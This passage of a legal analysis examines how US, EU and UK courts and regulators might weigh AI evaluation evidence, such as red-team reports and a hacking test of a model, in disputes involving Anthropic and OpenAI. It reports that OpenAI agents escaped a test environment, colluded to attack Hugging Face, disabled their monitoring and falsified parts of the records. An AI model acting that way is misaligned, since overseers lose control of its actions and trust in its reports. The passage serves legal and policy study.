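The statutes account for much of the difference between the rulings. Under section 3252, Lin needed evidence that an adversary might sabotage a system, and the government had none. Under FASCSA, the majority in Washington needed only evidence that Anthropic's restrictions might stop Claude from doing what the Pentagon wanted, and the company's own statements provided it. FASCSA also allows officials to delay notice in an emergency. But Henderson read FASCSA almost as narrowly as Lin read section 3252, so the wording alone did not determine the outcome.

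The two courts saw much of the same evidence. Michael's memorandum was the Pentagon's main source in Washington too, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). But Lin was also reviewing the posts of 27 February, which contained insults and banned all business between Anthropic and military contractors. The government conceded that no statute authorised that ban, and the posts made its motives look much worse than the formal determination alone did.

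Most of the remaining difference between the two rulings comes from how much each court deferred to the government. Both laws require a finding that no milder measure is reasonably available. Lin rejected that finding because she found no reasoning behind it, while the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion. According to CCIA, the D.C. Circuit majority said that "assessments of national security" call for "more deference". Lin accepted that the government deserves deference on such questions, but she relied on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court said that security concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role". She thought that officials who had no concrete reason to expect sabotage would lose even under the greatest deference.

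### Forecasts about national security

In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court considered how much evidence the government needs to support a security forecast. Congress had passed a law in 2024 that would ban the video app in the United States unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. The government feared that China would use the app to collect data on about 170 million Americans. TikTok replied that China had better ways to spy. The justices unanimously upheld the law. They gave substantial respect to the government's "informed judgment" and held that it could act on a reasonable inference from substantial evidence, even if China had not yet used the app this way.

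An agency could cite this decision to defend a forecast that a foreign intelligence service would misuse an AI model. Its defense would be stronger with evidence like the government's in *TikTok*, where the app collected a great deal of personal data and Chinese law required companies to assist with intelligence work. The agency might show what the model can do, how a foreign service could get past its safeguards, and what that service has done with similar tools. The Pentagon's theory that Anthropic would poison Claude had much less evidence behind it, because the government could not point to any attempt by the company to interfere with military operations.

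*TikTok* is weaker support for an agency than it may seem. Congress itself had named the company and made the forecast in the law under review, so the justices did not have to decide whether officials had met the conditions of an older statute. They also called their decision narrow and relied only on the public record, although the government had submitted classified evidence. An agency should therefore make its unclassified evidence as strong as it can and use classified evidence to add detail.

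### The appeals

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic accuses the majority of giving the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and argues that the Pentagon skipped the notice Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed panel rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

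The government had appealed Lin's March preliminary order to the Ninth Circuit, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. An appeal from her August judgment would also go to the Ninth Circuit. Unless a higher court intervenes, the Pentagon can use FASCSA to keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work on those systems. It cannot use section 3252 to do so, and it cannot punish contractors for unrelated business with Anthropic.

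## Proving the case in court when the regulator is the plaintiff

The two courts in the Anthropic dispute disagreed about how far to defer to the Pentagon, but a regulator that sues can expect almost no deference on the facts, because it is only one of the parties. If the FTC sued OpenAI over GPT-6.2 Astra, it would usually have to prove its facts by a preponderance of the evidence. It could not win just by showing that a reasonable official might have read the evidence as it did.

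OpenAI could also ask the judge to exclude the Zero Energy report as irrelevant, as hearsay, or as the product of an unreliable method. These objections would rarely work against an agency making its own decision. Federal judges apply the rules of evidence less strictly when a plaintiff wants a temporary order before trial, so an evaluation might help the FTC win a preliminary injunction but be excluded at trial.

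### Relevance and hearsay

Relevance is the easiest requirement to meet. Rule 401 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires only that evidence make a fact that matters more or less probable, and the Zero Energy runs would meet that standard in any lawsuit about the model's hacking ability. Under Rule 403, a judge can still exclude relevant evidence if the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof. OpenAI might argue that jurors who heard "12 out of 12" would assume any customer could do the same. The FTC could largely answer this by telling jurors at the outset that the safeguards were off.

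Hearsay is an out-of-court statement that a party offers as proof that the statement is true. The institute's report is hearsay if the FTC uses it to prove that the model got in. The logs of the runs may not be hearsay, because the rule concerns statements by people. In *People v. Goldsmith* (2014), the California Supreme Court held that images and data from a red-light camera were not hearsay because a machine had produced them. If a witness can show that the logs are genuine, the agency may be able to use them even if the court excludes the report.

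A company's own statements are usually the simplest to use. Under Rule 801(d)(2), a party cannot object to its own statements as hearsay, so OpenAI could not exclude its own system card on that ground. The federal rule also covers what employees say about their work. California is stricter and generally requires that the employee had authority to speak for the company. A junior engineer's message that a test environment was insecure might therefore be usable to prove the insecurity in federal court but not in a California court. In either court, the regulator could use the message to show that the company had been warned, because a warning gives notice whether or not it is correct.

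Government reports have their own exception to the hearsay rule. Rule 803(8) admits "factual findings" from a legally authorised investigation, and in *Beech Aircraft v. Rainey* (1988) the Supreme Court held that these include conclusions and opinions based on the facts. The case followed a Navy training plane crash that killed both pilots. Their spouses sued the manufacturer, claiming that the engine had lost power, but a Navy investigator's report gave pilot error as the most probable cause. The opposing party can keep such a report out by showing that it is untrustworthy. Judges consider how promptly the investigators worked, how skilled they were, whether they held a hearing, and whether they were biased.

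A CAISI evaluation might qualify for the public-records exception to the hearsay rule, although a company would argue that CAISI's reporting line to the White House is a source of bias. The AI Security Institute is also a public body, but it is British, and an American court cannot simply order its staff to testify, so the FTC would be wise to have its own expert repeat the test. The exception is narrower in California courts, where it covers records of an "act, condition, or event", and judges have been reluctant to admit officials' opinions under it.

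### Whether the method is reliable

Rule 702 governs expert testimony in federal court. Since December 2023, its text has required the party offering an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets four conditions. The expert's knowledge must help the court, the testimony must rest on sufficient facts or data, the methods must be reliable, and the opinion must reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case.

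In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed several factors for judging whether scientific testimony is reliable. The judge must assess the expert's method, not whether the conclusion seems right. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court extended this duty to testimony from technical experts such as engineers and said that judges could apply the factors flexibly.

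| *Daubert* factor | Red-team report | Uplift study |
|---|---|---|
| Can others test the claim, and have they? | Yes, if the testers kept their prompts and the developer has not blocked the method since | Yes, but a repeat can take months, and the company may have withdrawn the model |
| Peer review and publication | Rare, partly because publishing a working jailbreak is dangerous | More common, though companies may publish only a summary |
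| Known or potential error rate | Low for a claim that something happened once; usually unknown for a claim about how often | Researchers set the false-alarm rate in advance; small trials often miss real effects |
| Standards for using the method | Few, and results depend on the testers' skill | Many, borrowed from medical trials |
| General acceptance | Security experts accept it for finding weaknesses, less so for estimating risk | Scientists accept the design, but disagree about whether safe stand-ins predict real harm |

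An AI model often grades the results when there are too many transcripts for people to read, and its error rate can mislead. Suppose the model reviews 1,000 transcripts, 20 of which contain real help with an attack. It flags 18 of those 20, but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 980, which is 49. Only 18 of the 67 flagged transcripts, or about 27%, contain real help. The FTC's expert could truthfully testify that the model classified about 95% of the harmless transcripts correctly, even though most of the transcripts it flagged were harmless. Someone would have to read the 67 flagged transcripts before the expert relied on them.

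A judge would probably admit a well-documented red-team report or a properly run trial as evidence for a narrow claim. Expert testimony is more likely to be excluded when it goes beyond that claim. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician with lung cancer blamed chemicals called PCBs, and his experts relied partly on studies of infant mice that had received massive doses. The Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of their opinions because a judge may find "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the conclusion. An expert who forecast attacks on hospitals directly from the Zero Energy runs would risk exclusion for the same reason.

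California has its own version of this rule. In *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), a small maker of dental implants claimed that the university had ruined its prospects by mishandling a clinical trial. The company earned a profit of about $100,000 in 1998. Its expert estimated lost profits of $220 million to $1.2 billion by comparing the company with the industry's leaders, on the theory that it was equally innovative. The California Supreme Court held that the trial judge had properly excluded the expert's testimony as speculative.

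Under *Sargon*, the judge checks whether the material an expert used supports the opinion, but does not choose between two reasonable experts. A judge could easily find a forecast of the total damage from an AI model as speculative as the lost-profits forecast excluded in *Sargon*. California also still applies *People v. Kelly* (1976), which requires new scientific techniques to be generally accepted among specialists. A company might use this test more successfully against AI graders than against a simple replay of a jailbreak.

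The federal courts are considering Rule 707, which would apply Rule 702's reliability standards to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert, if an expert giving the same evidence would have to meet them. It would exempt simple scientific instruments. The judiciary's rules committee published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. The rule could not take effect before December 2027, given the remaining steps and the deadlines for sending rules to Congress.

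The proposal would matter for an AI grader's verdict that 67 transcripts were harmful, because the agency would be asking the court to trust the grader's judgement. It would probably matter little for a transcript that shows GPT-6.2 Astra breaking into a network, because the agency would not be asking the court to trust the model's judgement.

### How likely is "likely"?

Even after the judge admits the evaluation, an FTC unfairness claim under section 5(n) requires proof that substantial injury to consumers is at least "likely". Two data-security cases show how difficult this can be when a weakness is clear but it is unclear who, if anyone, was harmed.

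In *FTC v. D-Link* (2017), the FTC alleged that D-Link's routers and internet cameras had well-known security flaws. Judge James Donato dismissed the unfairness claim because the FTC had not identified a single consumer whose data or camera had been compromised. He called the injury a "mere possibility". But he gave the FTC a chance to amend that claim, and allowed it to pursue some of its claims that D-Link had deceived customers about security. D-Link settled in 2019 and agreed to run a software-security programme.

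The FTC had something close to a red-team finding in that case. On Donato's reasoning, a jailbreak of GPT-6.2 Astra without a known victim would be a poor basis for an unfairness claim, even if it worked every time. A deception claim would avoid this problem because it does not require a victim.

LabMD, a medical laboratory, had left a file with details of about 9,300 patients exposed on a file-sharing network. An administrative judge at the FTC dismissed the agency's case in 2015, finding that its staff had proved only a possible injury. The FTC's commissioners reversed the judge in 2016. They held that exposing sensitive medical information was itself an injury, and that a practice was "likely" to cause injury if it created a significant risk, so a small chance of a very large harm might be enough. The D.C. Circuit reasoned similarly about lead in *Ethyl*, but it was interpreting the word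 "endanger" in the Clean Air Act, which is easier to read that way than "likely".

The Eleventh Circuit suspended the FTC's order later in 2016, doubting that "likely" could include something with a low likelihood. It cancelled the order in 2018 for a different reason, so the meaning of "likely" is still unsettled. The FTC had told LabMD to run a reasonable data-security programme without specifying what to do or stop doing, and the court found that command too vague to enforce. An agency suing an AI company should also ask for something specific, such as blocking a named category of request and testing the block every month. A red-team finding would help the agency write that order.

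The answer may depend on whose injury the court considers. Suppose that each of 5,000 hospitals has an independent 0.1% chance of being attacked in the next year because of a model. An attack on any particular hospital is very unlikely, but the chance of at least one attack is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. The FTC could argue that the 99% figure is the right one because the statute refers to "consumers" in the plural, but it would still need evidence that each hospital's risk is 0.1%.

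### California's suit against OpenAI

When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026, he could cite an actual break-in. That July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation had escaped from their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two general laws. Section 17200 of the state's Business and Professions Code, known as the Unfair Competition Law, prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Section 3494 of the Civil Code lets public authorities end a public nuisance, which is roughly an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the whole community. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face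 hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants the judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the allegedly risky ones.

Bonta also wants civil penalties, which the Unfair Competition Law caps at $2,500 for each violation. The total would depend on what the judge counted as a violation. OpenAI could owe up to $200,000 if the judge counted each of 80 incidents, or up to $2.5 billion if the judge counted each of a million misled customers.

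Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents were escaping, broke its own internal policies, and misled the public about how securely it ran its tests. He says OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told the company days later, and has since admitted to his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state makes these allegations "based on information and belief" and will have to prove whatever OpenAI disputes.

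OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. If the whole industry knew of the problem before July, the attack would have been easier to foresee. Pusateri's point about the other labs would help OpenAI more if they learned of the problem after the attack. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a private suit against OpenAI and four other AI companies, gives some support to the later date. It alleges that, after the Hugging Face attack, several companies were reported to be investigating similar events, which eventually numbered in the thousands.

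Missing safeguards would weaken a case against a released product such as GPT-6.2 Astra, but in California's suit, running the models without safeguards is part of the alleged wrongdoing. The state can also name a victim, which avoids the main problem in *D-Link*. It still has to show that OpenAI is responsible for what the agents did and that a court order is needed to prevent more of it.

The California Supreme Court held in *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020) that a judge, not a jury, decides cases under the Unfair Competition Law, even when the state seeks penalties. Arguments that evidence would mislead a jury will therefore matter less, because the same judge must read disputed evidence to decide whether to exclude it and will then weigh whatever remains.

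### What OpenAI knew before July

Foreseeability depends on what OpenAI knew, or should have known, before the attack, but the nuisance claim may require actual knowledge. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court largely upheld a judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes, but it required proof that they had actually known of the hazard. If the judge applied that standard to OpenAI, a warning that somebody read would be much stronger evidence than one that everybody overlooked.

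The state could use published evaluations to show that OpenAI knew what its models could do. For example, it could offer the AI Security Institute's May report on GPT-5.5 and The Last Ones to prove notice, which avoids the hearsay problem. But knowing that a model can break into a network when asked is different from knowing that it will leave its test environment and attack an outside company.

OpenAI's February system card for GPT-5.3-Codex comes closer to that second point. Fortune (2026) reports that, according to the card, extra safeguards were necessary only when a high cyber risk was combined with the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had not seen that ability in the model. The state could use this to show that OpenAI understood the danger of the combination five months before the attack. OpenAI could reply that it had looked for the combination and not found it.

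The card also describes an older model. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The best capability evidence would therefore be any internal test of the research model from before July, and the state would have to get it from OpenAI.

The state's best public evidence is probably OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the report describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* says the behaviour behind the attack had emerged in the company's research environment more than two months earlier. The hearsay rule should not keep these statements out, because OpenAI made them. But investigators reviewing old logs can find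 signs from May that nobody noticed at the time, so the state needs to know who saw each sign and when.

The technical report also concludes that the guardrails OpenAI uses in its products would have detected the attack, which suggests that the company already had a precaution that would have helped. OpenAI might object to admitting the report's account of later improvements, since section 1151 of California's Evidence Code bars the use of repairs made after an event to prove negligence or other culpable conduct. The objection would be weaker against the report's findings about what happened, because investigating an accident differs from repairing its cause.

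Some of the state's other evidence came too late to prove foreseeability, because it doesn't show what OpenAI knew in July. Boone reports that Bonta cites the company's October disclosure that agents could disable their monitoring, and its November research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Both could still help to show that the danger continues, which matters for an injunction.

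OpenAI could also quote a blog post by one of the outside investigators, titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. The title helps OpenAI only a little, because the investigator had not been watching OpenAI's systems in May and June, and a harm can be foreseeable in general even if its details surprise everyone.

### METR's investigation as evidence

The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated with each other, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside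 their assigned tasks.

This is strong evidence of what the agents did but much weaker evidence that OpenAI could have foreseen it. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. Earlier incidents in training were outside its scope.

The report would also face a hearsay objection. METR is not a public body, so the exception in *Beech Aircraft* does not apply. The state could treat the findings as OpenAI's own if the company had clearly endorsed them, but a right to redact the report is not a clear endorsement. The state would do better to call the investigators as expert witnesses and get the transcripts from OpenAI. It would need the transcripts anyway, because under *People v. Sanchez* (2016), an expert in California cannot present case-specific facts as true merely by repeating someone else's account.

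OpenAI's lawyers would then attack the method, and METR's own disclosures would help them. The investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on what they call "often-unreliable AI agents" to analyse it. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the agents under investigation had successfully falsified small parts of the record. California presumes that a computer printout accurately represents the stored data, but not that the data are true, so the regulator would need to check each important passage against other logs. OpenAI would find it awkward to argue that its own models had made its records unreliable by tampering with them.

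A claim that METR was biased against OpenAI would be hard to sustain. The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models and changed some of the wording and tone after the company commented. They also acknowledge that they worried the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. These influences would tend to make the report more favourable to OpenAI, so its unfavourable findings deserve more weight.

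The state may need a longer investigation to win a useful order. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work, which could take weeks or months. After *LabMD*, those answers would help a plaintiff ask for a specific change instead of "reasonable" safety.

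OpenAI holds much of the missing evidence. In the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), sent on 4 August, a group of states demanded that the company preserve its records on the safety of its evaluations, including any internal complaints or recommendations about safeguards. They warned that a court could punish a failure to do so. California served a subpoena at the end of September, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered it mostly with public material and redacted messages. If the judge orders fuller disclosure, the internal messages from May and June should show whether anyone at OpenAI saw the warning signs at the time.

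## How the European Union and the United Kingdom treat the same evidence

A US agency can act before harm occurs only if its statute allows it to, as the lead-additives case showed. In the European Union, a general precautionary principle gives authorities similar permission across health and environmental law. The EU treaties name the principle without defining it, so judges have had to decide how much evidence it requires. Their leading cases concern food and chemicals, so applying them to an AI model that can hack would require reasoning by analogy.

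### Acting without full proof

The main case is *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). Farmers had long added small doses of antibiotics to feed to make animals grow faster. In December 1998 the Council, which is made up of ministers from the member states, banned four of these antibiotics, including virginiamycin, which only Pfizer made. The ministers feared that bacteria in animals would become resistant and pass that resistance to bacteria that infect people. Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), a reprint of the court's press release, says that nobody had proved this link when the Council acted.

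*The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana, 2002) describes mixed evidence on the use of virginiamycin in animal feed. A Danish laboratory warned that it could make bacteria resistant to a whole family of antibiotics, but admitted that there was no acute threat because Danish doctors did not yet use that family. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition thought the Danish data did not justify a ban, and said a full risk assessment would require figures on how much resistance passed from livestock to people. Denmark then submitted a study on live rats as new evidence that resistance could spread, but the committee replied that the study added nothing.

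The Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, upheld the ban. It held that the authorities did not need conclusive evidence that a risk was real or serious. But they could not rely on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture", or insist on zero risk. They first had to obtain from independent experts as thorough a scientific assessment as the time allowed. Politicians could then decide how much risk society should accept, and could reject the experts' advice if they gave reasons of at least the same scientific quality.

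A US court might have decided this differently. In the foam-insulation case, the Fifth Circuit rejected the finding about irritation because the agency had not estimated how likely irritation was in homes. The Council won even though the EU committee had complained about a similar gap.

Pfizer also argued that Danish hospitals had treated the infections successfully and that new drugs would replace any that stopped working. The court answered that resistance had appeared worldwide and was virtually irreversible. A regulator could use this reasoning against a company that planned to publish a model's weights, since nobody can take back the copies. The reasoning would apply less well to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI can switch off.

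The court decided a companion case, *Alpharma*, on the same day. The Council had banned another antibiotic, bacitracin zinc, without consulting the committee, because research had already linked its class of antibiotics to the highest risk of transfer. The court accepted this. A regulator might similarly argue that a new model belongs to a class of models that have broken into defended networks. The regulator would need evidence that the models were alike in the relevant way, because two models with the same test score may have very different safeguards.

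### A restriction despite favourable tests

The European Court of Justice's *Gowan Comércio Internacional e Serviços Lda v Ministero della Salute* (2010) concerned fenarimol, a fungicide that some governments suspected of disrupting hormones. Britain had assessed it for the EU and found the risks acceptable. The European Commission then asked for a study of fish over their whole life cycle, and the result was also favourable. But after several member states objected, the Commission approved fenarimol for only 18 months and only for certain crops, such as tomatoes and melons. The approval excluded grapes and apples, which had been part of fenarimol's main market.

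The court upheld the restrictions. It found that the concerns were not purely hypothetical, pointing to evidence from some member states and to general reports on chemicals that disrupt hormones. It also noted that the OECD had not finished its guidelines on testing for such effects.

That last reason could be very useful to an AI regulator, because AI testers also lack settled methods. In a US court, a company would use this to attack the evidence for a restriction, but under *Gowan* the regulator could cite it as a reason for caution. Testers are always improving their methods, though, so the methods might never be settled enough for a company to clear its product. The Regulatory Review's *European Court of Justice Fails to Scrutinize Precautionary Principle* says the judgment seems to confirm the most pessimistic views of the principle.

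The criticism is fair, but two features of the case limit it. Pesticide law required the company to prove that its product met the legal conditions, whereas most of the US statutes that could apply to AI put the burden of proof on the government. The approval also ran for a short, renewable term, and the Commission could add other crops once they had been assessed.

### What judges check

The authorities can act on incomplete evidence as a precaution, but the courts still check the evidence the authorities have. The usual test comes from a competition case, *Commission of the European Communities v Tetra Laval BV* (European Court of Justice, 2005). Tetra Laval dominated the market for drink cartons and wanted to buy Sidel, which made machines for producing plastic bottles. The Commission blocked the deal because it predicted that Tetra Laval would use its power over carton customers to make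 them buy Sidel's machines too, and would dominate the market for those machines by 2005.

The court ruled against the Commission and held that judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it includes everything relevant, and whether it can support the conclusion. It added that the quality of the evidence is particularly important when a forecast depends on chains of cause and effect that are "dimly discernible". A forecast that hackers will misuse GPT-6.2 Astra depends on such a chain.

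| The evidence must be | What the Commission would have to show about Zero Energy |
|---|---|
| Accurate | The logs confirm the 12 successes and identify the version tested |
| Reliable | The setup error did not decide the result |
| Consistent | Other tests of the model agree, or there is a good explanation for why they differ |
| Complete | The file covers the disabled safeguards, the missing security team and rival models |
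| Able to support the conclusion | The conclusion goes no further than the test, or other evidence covers the rest |

A health regulator relying on precaution can leave more uncertainty unresolved than the Commission could, because merger law required the Commission to allow the deal unless it could show harm to competition. The checks on the evidence are much the same, though. In *On crosswords and jigsaw puzzles*, Krajewski treats these checks as part of a general duty of care that also covers decisions about chemicals and medicines, and expects disputes over AI to raise the same problems.

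The EU's General Court recently used these checks to strike down a health measure. In 2019 the Commission had classified some powders of titanium dioxide, a white pigment, as suspected of causing cancer when inhaled. Chambers and Partners' *Titanium dioxide General Court strikes down classification as human carcinogen* explains that one study was decisive and that the EU's expert committee had not properly considered the particles' density when interpreting it. Density matters because particles clump together, and loose clumps take up more room in the lungs than the same weight of separate particles.

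In *Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification of titanium dioxide* (2025), the European Court of Justice confirmed that the classification was invalid because the committee had left out relevant factors. It also criticised the lower court for deciding for itself which density was right. EU judges, like US judges, can ask whether the experts considered a problem but cannot resolve it themselves. If the Commission relied on Zero Energy without mentioning the disabled safeguards, it could lose for leaving out a relevant factor.

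Krajewski doubts that judges can do much more than this. EU judges are generalists who in practice neither appoint experts nor question them, and the challenger has to produce enough evidence to make the official finding implausible. An assessment can be consistent and still be wrong. He compares checking consistency without expert knowledge to doing a jigsaw in dim light, using only the shapes of the pieces. An AI company would usually know enough to find a flaw in a test, but a small firm or a campaign group might not.

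### Proportionality

EU measures must also be proportionate. They must be suitable for their aim, and their disadvantages must not be out of proportion to it. If several measures would work, the authorities should choose the least onerous one. Proportionality applies throughout EU law, whereas the similar requirement that defeated the US asbestos ban came from a single statute. EU courts enforce proportionality lightly in technical fields. In *Gowan*, the European Court of Justice said it would overturn the measure only if it was "manifestly inappropriate".

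Proportionality means that an evaluation should test the proposed measure as well as the model. Suppose testers send 200 disguised hacking requests to GPT-6.2 Astra. The current safeguards let 20 through, and a proposed filter lets 2 through. Requiring the filter would stop 18 of those 20 and keep the model on sale. Withdrawing the model would stop the other 2 as well, but all users would lose access to it.

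The Commission would need evidence that the remaining 2 were dangerous enough to justify withdrawal, for example because one success could shut down a hospital. The Commission should also count how many harmless requests the filter blocks, since blocking them is one of the filter's drawbacks.

A precautionary measure must also be objective and non-discriminatory. If a rival model performed as well on Zero Energy and had similar safeguards, the Commission would have to explain why it restricted only OpenAI's model.

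### Laws that were not written for these models

The EU's closest equivalent to the US Consumer Product Safety Act is the General Product Safety Regulation of 2023. It requires authorities to take the precautionary principle into account, and lists a product's learning and predictive functions among the things they should consider. But it protects the health and safety of consumers, so, like the US law, it is a poor fit for an attack on a company's network. The precautionary principle can let authorities act on incomplete proof of a risk, but only if the law covers that kind of harm.

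The Digital Services Act of 2022 applies to online platforms and search engines, and places extra duties on those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services, and must also assess those risks before adding a feature likely to have a critical effect on them. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether the social network X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform. Grok is an AI model that people had used to make sexualised images of real people.

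In a case like this, the Commission has to show that the company's assessment or precautions were inadequate, but it does not have to forecast how many people the model will harm. A red-team finding that simple prompts produce illegal images would be good evidence of inadequacy. The Zero Energy result would be much less useful, because the Act mainly concerns what happens on and through large platforms and search engines, not attacks on other companies' networks.

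### A law written for AI

The EU's AI Act of 2024 avoids most of these difficulties. It covers general-purpose AI models directly and places extra duties on developers of those with "systemic risk". The main sign of systemic risk is high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes a model has if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk on other grounds, including its benchmark results. So a capability evaluation can help establish that the law applies, which it could not do under the older US statutes. The Act's preamble lists offensive cyber capabilities among the risks to consider.

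Developers of these models must test them, including with adversarial testing, and reduce the risks they find. The Commission can also run its own tests. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, its AI Office may evaluate a model either to judge compliance when the information it has requested is not enough, or to investigate systemic risks. An alert from the Act's scientific panel can prompt a systemic-risk investigation. The European Commission's *Article 92* page adds that the Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an API (a connection for software) or to its source code.

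Under Article 93, the Commission may require a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", which is less than proof that harm is likely. It may also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The article does not repeat the "serious and substantiated" condition for these harsher measures and requires only that they be necessary and appropriate. A court would probably apply the principle of proportionality and require at least as much evidence for a recall as for a new safeguard.

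Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) says these powers took effect on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* counts them among the most far-reaching powers any government has claimed over frontier AI. But the evaluation unit had only 36 people in July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

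The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By late November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The reported steps so far are requests and warnings, so no court has had a reason to decide what "serious and substantiated" means.

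### Rationality review in the United Kingdom

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, and since leaving the EU it no longer applies the precautionary principle as a general rule of law. A company that challenges a British regulator usually asks for judicial review. The court decides whether the regulator had the power to act, followed a fair procedure, considered what was relevant, and made a decision that a reasonable authority could make. The last of these tests is called rationality review.

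*R (Mott) v Environment Agency* (2016) is a leading example of a court reviewing whether a scientific prediction was rational. Mr Mott caught salmon in the Severn Estuary with a putcher rank, an old kind of fish trap. The agency had no power to limit this kind of fishing until 2009 (HCR Law, *R (Mott) v Environment Agency*, 2016). The agency then cut his catch from an estimated 600 salmon a year to 30, and later to fewer, mainly to protect River Wye salmon. A High Court judge held that the limits were irrational.

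The Court of Appeal disagreed. According to Estates Gazette's summary, it held that judges should be "very slow" to find an expert regulator's scientific conclusion perverse, especially when it is an educated prediction. Langley adds that judges should be careful about rejecting expert advice without independent expert evidence. In a later case, quoted in Landmark Chambers' *Court of Appeal rules on application of Natural England's nutrient neutrality guidance*, the court gave "some conspicuous factual or scientific error" as an example of what would justify intervening.

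Mr Mott still won compensation. The limits had made his fishery uneconomic, and both the Court of Appeal and, in *R (Mott) v Environment Agency* (2018), the UK Supreme Court held that imposing them without payment breached his human right to property. A regulator may therefore have to pay compensation even when a restriction is scientifically rational. OpenAI would have a weaker claim than Mr Mott, because human-rights law protects existing property much better than the hope of future sales.

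### The status of the AI Security Institute's results

The institute that ran Zero Energy is part of a government department and is not a regulator. No statute gives its findings special force, and companies let it test unreleased models voluntarily. If it reports that GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a network, OpenAI does not have to do anything. A regulator can use the report as evidence but has to decide for itself whether to act.

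Under *Mott*, courts defer to the expert body that Parliament assigned the task. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, so a court would defer to its judgment about illegal content on a social network. If Ofcom merely repeated the institute's conclusion about hacking, a court would have less reason to defer. Ofcom would do better to ask for the transcripts, have its own staff examine them, and record why it agreed. In judicial review, it would also have a duty to explain its reasoning candidly to the court.

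Ofcom can get evidence without the institute. The Online Safety Act lets it demand information, require a company to demonstrate how its systems work, and commission a report from an outside expert. Ofcom opened its own investigation into X over Grok in January 2026. But the Act mainly covers content that people share or find online. As passed, it gave Ofcom no general power over what an AI model can do to someone else's network.

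British regulators have more power over the potential victims of an attack. Under the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, operators of essential services, such as hospitals and electricity networks, must take appropriate measures to protect their systems. A regulator could use the Zero Energy report to show that a common set of defences is no longer adequate. The disabled safeguards would matter less here, since operators must prepare for attackers using any capable model, including ones without safeguards.

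### Zero Energy in Brussels and London

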